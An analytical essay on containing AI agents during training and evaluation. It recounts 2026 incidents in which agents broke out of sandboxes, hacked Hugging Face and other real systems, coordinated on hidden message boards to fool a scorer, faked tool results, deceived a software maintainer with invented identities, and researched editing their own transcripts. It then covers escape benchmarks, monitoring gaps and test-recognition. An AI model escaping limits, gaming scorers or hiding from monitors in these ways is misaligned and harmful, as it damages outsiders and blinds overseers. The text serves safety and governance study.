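The boundary has to include employees, because they can open any of these barriers. According to MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024), OpenAI said it gave researchers only the access their work required and made access to sensitive resources subject to approval from several people. It also said it strictly controlled the automated pipelines that change its infrastructure's code.

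Rules that prevent any one person from opening the boundary alone were meant mainly to protect weights and algorithms from theft, but they also help if a contained agent misleads an employee. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* also mentions insider-risk programmes, which companies use to look for employees who might misuse their access. An AI agent with an employee's permissions deserves at least as much scrutiny as the employee.

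Staff also need to be able to stop a job without relying on it to shut itself down. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a system called Control Room, which cuts off a research workload's access to model output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. OpenAI built it into the systems that run the models, so research teams don't have to write their own off switches. That is fast for an organisation, but an agent can still issue many commands in 35 seconds.

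These approvals take up researchers' time. If thousands of researchers change environments every day and each change needs two signatures, the work slows down or people start signing without reading. A sensible rule would require several approvals only for changes that open a new route through the boundary, and each new route would expire after a set time.

### What containment costs

OpenAI says that meeting the new standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't say how much money it spent. Right after the July incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then went through the workloads one at a time. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's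 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that the largest planned runs were still on hold while smaller ones continued.

The strictest rules applied to Astra, a model then in development. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, a significant number of workloads had still not been moved to the new environment. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. This partly answers Ball's worry that broad restrictions would damage safety research, because a developer can choose which work to delay longest.

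A second pause, in September, lasted 11 days, according to IT之家. With the two weeks in the summer, that makes 25 days, more than half of the six-week delay that Amodei called "very substantial". The total is only a rough guide, because the two pauses covered different work. Much of the lost time also went into rebuilding an environment that people were already using. A developer that starts with a proper boundary would avoid some of this, although new models will keep exposing weaknesses that need repair.

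Monitoring requires ongoing resources. OpenAI used to focus it on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, and did not monitor every run that used tools. Since August it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as the earlier Sol. It required monitoring for Astra whenever the model ran with tools. By November OpenAI had extended monitoring to most internal and external deployment, including every internal deployment with tools.

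OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the figure varies widely between workloads. The percentage would be smaller for a whole training run. If a reinforcement-learning run used half its compute to generate attempts and half to update the weights, monitoring would add about 10 percent to the total. OpenAI has also reserved what it calls substantial compute for testing the boundary continuously.

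Physical disconnection would be far more burdensome. The scientists' letter of October 2026 lists it first, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that research teams would essentially have to move into the data centres, "in Iowa or somewhere around the world", as quoted by UNN. He called this a huge overhead and wasn't sure that the security benefits would justify it for a company that did it alone.

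His doubt about acting alone is weaker if a law binds every developer, because rivals would carry the same burden, though the overhead would remain. An air gap would also leave the tests inside it unprotected, as Babcock and colleagues warned. As a compromise, developers could disconnect only the clusters that run the most dangerous models and send logs out over hardware that physically carries data in one direction. Researchers could then read results from elsewhere, but they would have to be on site to start or change an experiment.

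### What has to come out

A coding agent can do many of its exercises in a nearly empty sandbox, but an agent that does AI research needs chips for experiments, the developer's training code and often the weights of an existing model to build on. It therefore has legitimate access to most of what a thief would want, along with the means to run more copies of itself inside the boundary. A developer can limit the agent to a fixed number of chips, give it smaller models to practise on, and let it use a model through a service that never hands over the weights. OpenAI says it is further restricting access to weights. But results from small models do not always hold for large ones, so at some point the research has to use large models.

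The research output also has to leave the boundary, or the research is useless. This is the biggest difference between containing an AI researcher and containing other software. Suppose an agent improves the program that grades answers during training, but its version contains a subtle error that gives high marks for hiding mistakes. The reviewers see better scores and accept the change. Two months later, the developer trains a new model with the altered program, and the model learns to hide its mistakes, even though every barrier from the sandbox to the internet link worked. This would happen whether the error was sabotage or an accident.

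How much a developer can do about this depends on what is coming out. Someone can check a reported result by repeating the experiment, ideally without using the agent's own code. People can read code, but perhaps not enough of it. At Anthropic the daily volume of merged code has grown eightfold, while careful reading has hardly sped up. A second AI model can help, although one from the same family may have the same blind spots. Weights are the hardest to check because nobody can read a model's intentions from billions of numbers, so the developer has to rely mostly on tests of what the new model does.

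OpenAI's offline environment covers only part of this path, because its September guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to internal deployment. Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, protections in the surrounding system and monitoring. A model kept offline during training could use its new access to write code for its successor, so a containment duty aimed at self-improvement would also have to cover internal deployment.

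Lampson's transitivity rule extends confinement to any untrusted program that a confined program calls. A modern version could cover building a program as well as calling one, so that any successor model a contained system helped to train would also start in containment. The developer would also record which AI system wrote or changed each piece of training code, data and grading software. If a flaw turned up later, the developer could use the record to find every model that might have inherited it.

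For a company like Anthropic, where AI writes most of the new code, this rule would apply to practically every future model. Each would have to stay inside the boundary until the developer had convincing evidence about the model itself, no matter how carefully the developer had guarded the network while building it.

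## How containment failed in 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly attacked or misused outside systems while OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were testing or training them. A stronger boundary would have helped only at OpenAI, where agents broke through a closed one. Anthropic's agents passed through a boundary that everyone believed was closed but that a configuration mistake had left open. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and some of them misused it.

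### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest breach hit Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to turn a known software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure what its models could do without them. Each agent was supposed to work alone, cut off from the internet.

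The trouble had started two months earlier in ordinary training, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't open, so it tried to reach the internet and failed. Within days, other agents were leaving each other notes on an internal service. By 26 May some agents had got online, and around then an OpenAI team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access.

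On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were exchanging messages and reaching further into the network, but advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service they were using, and responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

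Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single server to administrator-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Fortune reported that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

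Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The alarm of 27 June is the most instructive because the monitoring worked and the responders understood much of what they saw, yet they let the run continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. That may explain the decision, but it also shows that nobody was required to escalate it.

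A containment rule could take that choice away from the staff on duty by requiring them to stop any run that has crossed an intended limit. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. Its safety and security teams now have 30 minutes to show that an alert is a false alarm, or they must pause the run, according to Fortune. The June alarm was genuine, so this procedure would have stopped the run.

### What the agents were trying to do

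Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most took part in neither.

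Many of the agents that did had an impossible task. ExploitGym includes 198 exercises that no model has ever solved, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents quickly found a way to produce correct answers without doing the work. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, but OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to get around.

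OpenAI's own report puts more weight on a simpler motive, that the agents wanted to find the solutions online. If that were their only motive, keeping solutions off the internet would remove most of the temptation. Prevention is harder if the investigators are right, because any outside system that might hold information about a test is a possible target.

The agents' written reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, arguing that the research would help the other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly took part. Because the agents influenced one another, good judgement in each agent would have been a poor substitute for a containment boundary.

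Agents had faked tool results in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined. All the fakes they found were small experiments, apparently aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI models that often made mistakes, and they could not question the main model involved. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself, which had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings.

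OpenAI's report found that the model behind most of the attack had learned some of this behaviour during training. It was sometimes rewarded when it completed a task by probing its surroundings without permission, and it probed more often as training went on. Part of its training also took place while the message board and the unauthorised route to the internet were open. A leak in a training environment can therefore change the model as well as harm outsiders, and repairing the environment does not undo the change.

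A containment rule should also say what happens to the model after a breach. An order to stop a model works only if the developer knows where every copy is. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model involved in this breach, along with models derived from it, and locked away the weights. But on 29 July it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down.

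### A boundary left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and all took place in or through an environment belonging to Irregular, a firm that builds and helps run such tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

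In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. It eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It had noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model attacked the third organisation after scanning roughly 9,000 targets. It stopped when it realised that its target was real.

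Anthropic sees a possible trend towards better behaviour in newer models, but rightly says that three incidents are too few to establish one. Even the best-behaved model broke in before it stopped.

A harder boundary would not have helped, because the weakness was that nobody had checked it. The remedy is also cheap. Before every run, someone tries to reach the internet from the machine the agent will use, and the run starts only if the attempt fails. A rule would have to say who does this. When a developer and a contractor share an environment, each can easily assume that the other has checked, so the duty should stay with the developer even when it hires someone else to run the test. (The wider problem of several developers relying on the same testing firms belongs to the question of who verifies containment.)

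### Internet access granted on purpose

In its *Incident Report*, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the 122 runs in its comparison of two practice networks. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious incident, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them.

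AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It says this was an acceptable risk with earlier models, but that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, badly configured instructions made things worse by leading the agent to believe it could solve the exercise only by going beyond its task. But agents also misbehaved when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

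When an agent is deliberately given internet access, the rules have to specify what it may do with that access, and someone has to watch during the run and be able to block an action. Checking that the internet is unreachable would make no sense in this case. A rule could, for example, allow the agent to download a tool from an approved list but forbid it from writing to a stranger, since both actions need a connection but only the message gives an outsider reason to object.

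Real incidents do not always fit one category. In May, OpenAI had given some training agents controlled access to the web, and one of them misused it by using a login token that a Hugging Face user had accidentally exposed. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face's platform. A developer can rarely know beforehand which failure it will have, so it would need to meet all three sets of requirements.

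### Breaches outside hacking tests

The July incidents all came from tests in which people had asked models to hack and had removed safeguards. OpenAI's experience in May is evidence that the problem is not confined to such tests, because the task then was to fill in a spreadsheet, which has nothing to do with hacking.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, in which an internal model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The internal model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only on the company's Slack, but the contest rules called for entrants to publish them. The model spent an hour getting past its sandbox, where earlier models had given up, and then published its results.

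OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries. One of them was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited its source. The damage was slight, but the incident shows how research results can escape. Unlike a stolen password, which a company can replace, an idea can't be taken back once others have read it.

None of the 2026 breaches is known to involve a model building its own successor. The contest comes closest, because a model was doing AI research when it crossed the boundary. But it was improving the training of a small model, under human direction.

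OpenAI's next breach happened in training on 20 September. Business Standard reports that an agent reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was meant to have no internet access. This was the least harmful of these cases but perhaps the most discouraging, because OpenAI had spent the previous two months tightening its controls to prevent such a breach.

### Who noticed, and how late

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems, but OpenAI had noticed agents misbehaving inside its own network. Accounts of who discovered the attack differ, and both are partly right. The National Law Review credits an AI company other than OpenAI, while OpenAI's report describes several alerts from its own monitoring, starting in June.

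Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. The credentials had already stopped working, which is how OpenAI learned that it was behind the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

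OpenAI published its account of the contest model the same day and said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring staff access to the model several weeks earlier. The statement concerned one model under new safeguards, but in general a clean record means little when the developer may not yet have noticed a breach.

The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. General security monitoring raised the alarm at AISI, but the project maintainer had probably become suspicious earlier, since the agent was still running and responded when challenged.

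| Case | Intended limit | Kind of failure | Who noticed | Delay before detection | Delay before disclosure | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training contest | Post results only on Slack | Agent defeated a closed boundary | OpenAI | Short, as OpenAI quickly closed the post | At least several weeks | Unwanted publication of a research method |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | No internet, no contact between agents | Agents defeated a closed boundary | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI noticed activity in its own network | About two days at Hugging Face; nine days before OpenAI made the connection | Ten days after the attack began, one day after OpenAI made the connection | Stolen credentials, private data and code; four other services affected |
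| Anthropic, April to July | No internet | Mistake left the boundary open | Anthropic, in a later review | About three months for the earliest | Six days after Anthropic had found all three | Three organisations breached; malicious software ran on 15 systems |
| AISI, 25–28 July | Internet allowed, but only for the exercise | Agents misused permitted access | AISI; a project maintainer separately rejected the code | Up to three days | Seven days | Deception of real people; AISI found no lasting harm |
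| OpenAI, 20 September | No internet during training | Agent defeated a closed boundary | OpenAI | Ten days at most | Ten days at most | Contact with an outside chatbot; no reported damage |

The organisations disclosed the July incidents within about a week of understanding them. Anthropic took much longer to detect its case, and a disclosure deadline that starts only when the developer notices would not shorten that delay. OpenAI's agents first got online without permission on 26 May, eight weeks before the public heard anything. A reporting rule would therefore need to cover breaches of internal limits that have not yet hurt anyone outside the company.

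### No general failure rate

Nobody can calculate how often containment fails across the industry, because developers do not routinely publish the number of uneventful runs. Anthropic and AISI did publish totals for their own reviews. Anthropic found about one bad run in 23,500, while AISI found about one in 12.

Much of the gap comes from which runs they counted. Anthropic included every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, while all of AISI's agents had access from the start. The choice of model also mattered. AISI's ten bad runs included one by GPT-5.6 Sol, in 35 attempts, and none by five other models, in 44. The other nine must therefore have come from Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts, so about one in five of its runs went wrong.

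Even these figures are unreliable, because most of the actions at AISI belonged to one sustained line of activity and later agents built on what earlier ones had left. The same problem applies to OpenAI's 700 attackers, who recruited each other. Counting them as 700 separate failures would exaggerate how many independent decisions went wrong, but counting them as one would leave out how quickly the failure spread.

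### What the companies paused

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found signs of unwanted internet access. It resumed its own tests of unreleased models after a short break but kept external tests on hold for longer. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most had resumed by the end of August, while others were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

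Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the pauses were meant to give the company time to introduce live monitoring and harden its sandboxes. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria. AISI shut down its evaluation within an hour of the alert and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

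OpenAI's two pauses, in summer and September, were broader, and it used them to rebuild its training environments. All of these measures were voluntary and began after an incident, so they are evidence that developers can stop when they want to. They are weaker evidence about whether a developer would stop on a regulator's order while a competitor continued.

### Ordinary errors or outgrown boundaries

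Considerable evidence supports LeCun's view that these were engineering failures. Someone at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access in May, and responders let a compromised run continue in June. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) therefore stresses gaps in monitoring and governance. Anthropic's models used basic methods, such as trying weak passwords, after passing through a boundary that nobody had properly checked. OpenAI also found that the automatic review it uses in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Competent security staff could have prevented much of this with existing tools.

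Supporters of the other reading can point out that OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws. The contest model kept going where its predecessors had stopped. AISI's permissive set-up had seemed acceptable with earlier models and stopped being acceptable even though it hadn't changed. OpenAI also had another breach in September, when it was far more attentive.

Security error is the better explanation for Anthropic's open boundary, but even in that case it is incomplete. A model that gave up easily would probably have left the open connection unused, or at least would not have scanned thousands of strangers' machines. Organisations have always made configuration mistakes, but these agents search for them persistently and in large numbers, and sometimes share what they find.

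The companies no longer give a purely technical explanation for the failures. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In a later assessment, it admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". OpenAI concluded that the July breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to the security news site CyberScoop. It also found that the instructions it gives models in its products could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer in the same test. A containment rule cannot rely on such instructions, because the boundary has to hold when the model ignores them.

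The two readings differ on how long a repair can be trusted. If careless engineering were the only problem, a well-built boundary would keep working until somebody changed it. If capability matters too, the developer has to test the boundary again with each more capable model, even if nothing else has changed. The events of early July support repeated testing. OpenAI found a serious compromise, closed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its tests. A day later, agents got back on the internet through a flaw it had not known about.

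## How containment could be tested

A useful test of a boundary has to find the weaknesses that nobody knows about yet, like the flaw that let OpenAI's agents back onto the internet in July 2026. It also has to cover more than the barriers themselves, because a breach usually does serious harm only when several things go wrong together. A tester can examine them as four separate questions:

- Can the system get out if it tries as hard as it can?
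- Does it try during ordinary work?
- Would anyone notice if it got out?
- Could people stop it before it did damage?

A developer can do well on some of these and badly on others. OpenAI's monitoring raised a genuine alarm two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the run continued, so testing only the alarms would have given false reassurance. A model that rarely tries to escape also does not make up for a weak boundary.

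### Can the system get out?

One approach is to plant known weaknesses in a sandbox and count how often a model escapes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of 18 such tasks. The sandbox is a container, which isolates a program but shares the core of the operating system beneath it. The researchers ran each container inside a virtual machine, so that a model that escaped would still be confined. They hid a short text in the virtual machine, outside the container, and a model succeeds if it can read out the text. They told the model to escape but not which weakness to look for.

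In the first round, each model made five attempts per task. GPT-5 succeeded in 50 percent of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 percent, though the paper elsewhere gives Opus 56 percent. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18 percent. Many attempts cost about a dollar. The large models did well on tasks that would take a security professional less than half an hour, but none succeeded at the two hardest levels.

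GPT-5.2 scored 27 percent, far below its predecessor. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But it also refused 4 of the 18 tasks at the start, and in 92 percent of its failures it stopped working before its budget ran out. A low score can therefore mean that a model is unwilling to escape rather than unable. A regulator who used such scores would have to require tests on a version of the model that makes a full effort.

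The benchmark measures a model's skill, not the strength of any particular developer's boundary, since the testers planted the weaknesses and nobody was watching for intruders. It does support the paper's general advice that developers should treat an ordinary container as insufficient. The paper cites British government guidance that calls for at least a virtual machine around the container. The testers' own set-up also needed repairs, because models found four unplanned ways out. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a separate benchmark for this problem, SandboxEval. It checks whether the software that runs AI tests leaks data, lets a model change files without permission or gives it unwanted network access.

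Testing the strength of a real boundary requires attacking it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes an attack by the company's own strongest models. Teams of agents worked on isolated copies of its research infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*. They tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, or communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. OpenAI gave them source code, configuration details and descriptions of possible vulnerabilities. In some tests, it assumed that the inner layers had already failed. The agent in these tests began with complete control of the host computer and no sandbox or monitoring in its way, so only the outer layers stood between it and the internet.

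The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that had kept an outside connection. Some flaws let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found four hidden ways to signal to each other, although in most of those tests OpenAI had pointed them towards the channel or supplied the method. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's overall judgement that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This narrow claim does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or easy routes that the monitors would catch.

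OpenAI fixed what it could and resumed training on 1 October. ETV Bharat reports that it has since made large-scale red-teaming part of the safety cases used to decide whether training may proceed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But red-teamers can look in the wrong places. OpenAI had already red-teamed its research environments during its two-week pause in the summer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and a month later a model in training still got out through a configuration error.

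A possible pass mark is that attackers at least as capable as the contained model, with full knowledge of the defences and an agreed computing budget, find no complete route out. OpenAI's September campaign would have failed this test, which is normal for a first round, since its purpose is to find weaknesses. The pass mark should apply to the last round, after the repairs and before training resumes.

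### Does it try?

To answer this question, the tester gives the model ordinary work and never mentions escaping. The work contains an obstacle, and a forbidden way around it leads only into a simulated outside world. Some tasks should be impossible, because the agents in the July incident were mostly stuck on exercises that no model had solved.

AISI ran a simulation of this kind on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack involved tampering with software that other people would install. These figures count only completed attacks, so the models may have attempted attacks in more runs. Astra may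 be more willing to attack than Sol, or it may just be better at finishing, so a tester should count attempts and successes separately. Willingness can change from one model to the next, as OpenAI found when its contest model kept pushing against its sandbox.

An AI doing research could also cause harm through bad work that doesn't look like an attack. The survey of security benchmarks describes RedCode, which uses more than 4,000 cases to test whether agents will run or write code known to be risky. Across 19 models, agents were more likely to reject dangerous operating-system commands than code with subtle bugs. They would therefore be likely to accept a grading program with a hidden error, which could corrupt the next model's training.

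A reasonable pass mark would be no unauthorised escape attempts in 3,000 varied runs. Training need not end if a model fails, but the developer would have to plan for escape attempts as routine events.

### Would anyone notice?

The most direct test is a staged escape. A red team carries out forbidden actions at times the monitoring staff don't know in advance, and someone records which actions raise an alarm. A replay takes fewer resources. The developer runs the records of a past incident through its current monitoring to see when it would have raised an alarm.

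OpenAI replayed the July incident with its expanded monitoring in place. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. The team would have had more than 30 hours to respond before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

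The replay was an easier test than the next real incident will be, because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after studying this attack. The recorded agents also could not react to being watched, whereas live ones might. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in July did extensive research on how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. A fairer replay would use incidents that the system's designers had never seen, such as another developer's.

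The breach of 20 September provides evidence from a real incident, but it is a single case. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In a pilot review during the summer, outside evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. A replay would probably miss such a flaw because it starts from records that have already been collected.

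To pass, monitoring could have to detect all of 300 staged escapes of different kinds. The test would also need a limit on false alarms. If monitoring wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million training episodes (an episode is one attempt by the model at one task), staff would face 10,000 alerts. Clearing them at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, and staff would start closing alerts without reading them long before they finished.

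### Could people stop it in time?

OpenAI's published targets suggest that, in the worst case, it would take roughly an hour, or slightly more, to shut a system down after a concern surfaces. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, Help Net Security reports. Staff then have 30 minutes to dismiss the alert, and the shutdown system needs 35 seconds.

A response time of an hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took more than 30 hours to get from their sandbox into Hugging Face, but too slow for Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, which ran on real systems even though it was online for about an hour. OpenAI has therefore removed the human decision for the clearest kind of breach. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

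Staff had seen warning signs weeks before the July attack, so speed was not the main problem. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signs "could have triggered an earlier response", Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. A test of the off switch would not have revealed this problem. The developer needs unannounced drills that include the people who decide whether to stop a run, preferably on a run that they badly want to finish. Each drill should be timed from the first forbidden action until every copy of the model has stopped, including related versions like the one OpenAI at first overlooked in July.

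If staff stopped the model before any simulated damage in each of 60 drills, the developer could estimate that the failure rate is below about 5 percent. The time limit for stopping the model should depend on how quickly it could do harm with its tools, and an hour is too long for an agent that can publish software.

### How much a clean record proves

These pass marks come from a calculation that assumes the attempts are independent and each has the same probability *p* of ending in an escape. The probability of *n* clean attempts in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest escape rate still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this expression equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

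| Clean attempts | Highest escape rate still plausible | Escapes this would allow in a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 450,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

(For five attempts the approximation is poor, so the table gives the exact value.)

In the first round of SandboxEscapeBench, each model had five attempts per task. Five attempts without an escape prove almost nothing. Even 3,000 clean attempts would be consistent with a thousand escapes in a run of a million episodes. If the true rate were one escape per million episodes, a run of that length would still have a 63 percent chance of at least one escape. A regulator who wanted to show that this chance was no more than 1 percent would need about 300 million clean attempts.

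At a dollar each, three million attempts would cost three million dollars, which would not rule out such a test. But attempts that cheap are short. The first models tested on SandboxEscapeBench could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt, while later ones could use up to 100 million. OpenAI's red-teaming used hundreds of billions of tokens in total. If the total was 300 billion and each attempt took 100 million, OpenAI made 3,000 attempts. If all of them had been clean, they would have established a rate of at most one in a thousand.

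Testing the layers separately takes far fewer attempts. Suppose the sandbox holds in 300 attempts, the virtual machine holds in another 300 that start outside the sandbox, and the network barrier holds in another 300 that start from full control of the host machine. Each layer's failure rate then has an upper bound of 1 percent, and multiplying the three bounds gives one in a million after 900 attempts. The confidence that all three bounds hold at once is lower, about 86 percent. OpenAI's tests that assumed the inner layers had failed used the same approach. But the multiplication is valid only if the later tests start from the position an AI would be in after actually breaking through the earlier layers, including any passwords and knowledge it had picked up on the way.

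### Why the attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and AI agents can badly violate that assumption. In the July incident, some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that the others could learn from. Each failure may then make the next attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose a developer tests 3,000 agents in 30 groups of 100, and the members of each group share everything they find. If each group succeeds or fails as a whole, the developer has only 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 percent to about 10 percent.

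Even when kept apart, copies of one model tend to try similar ideas and overlook the same flaws because they have the same weights. After the first few hundred attempts, a thousand more may add little. Testers learn more by varying the attackers, for instance by using models from different developers, including human specialists and giving attackers different starting points.

The boundary also changes. When thousands of researchers constantly edit the environments, as at OpenAI, an attempt from last month tested a boundary that may no longer exist. The developer could reuse old results only for components that nobody has changed since.

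### Attackers weaker than the next model

A clean record also applies only to attackers of about the same ability. None of the first models tested on SandboxEscapeBench solved a task at the two hardest levels. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, solved every task at least once in five attempts.

The jump was somewhat smaller than it looks, because Mythos Preview had up to 40 times as many tokens, and "at least once in five" counts one success in five attempts the same as five. Mythos Preview failed 14 times, so if it made the full 90 attempts, it succeeded in about 84 percent of them, compared with roughly half for Opus 4.5. In all 14 failures the sandbox had stopped responding, which Marchand and colleagues attribute to the model's own attacks. They count a crash as a failure, reasoning that in real use it would attract attention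 and end the agent's ability to act.

On this benchmark, success depended on the token budget as well as the model's ability. It rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, so a weakness missed at one budget may be found at ten times that budget. A rule that specified only the attacking model would let a developer choose a small budget.

A boundary has to be built before the model it will contain, so the first models to attack it will always be earlier ones. Testers can try to compensate by giving those models inside knowledge, as OpenAI did, but the benchmark provides limited evidence that this is an unreliable substitute for a stronger attacker. Telling each model which weakness was present roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but hardly improved GPT-5's once it had a reasonable budget. It would be safer to repeat the attack throughout training with the partly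 trained model, and to stop as soon as it gets out.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. If it recognises nine out of ten tests and never misbehaves in those, only 300 of 3,000 clean runs contain information about its normal behaviour, and the upper bound on its rate of escape attempts rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. If it recognises every test, the tester learns nothing about how it behaves elsewhere.

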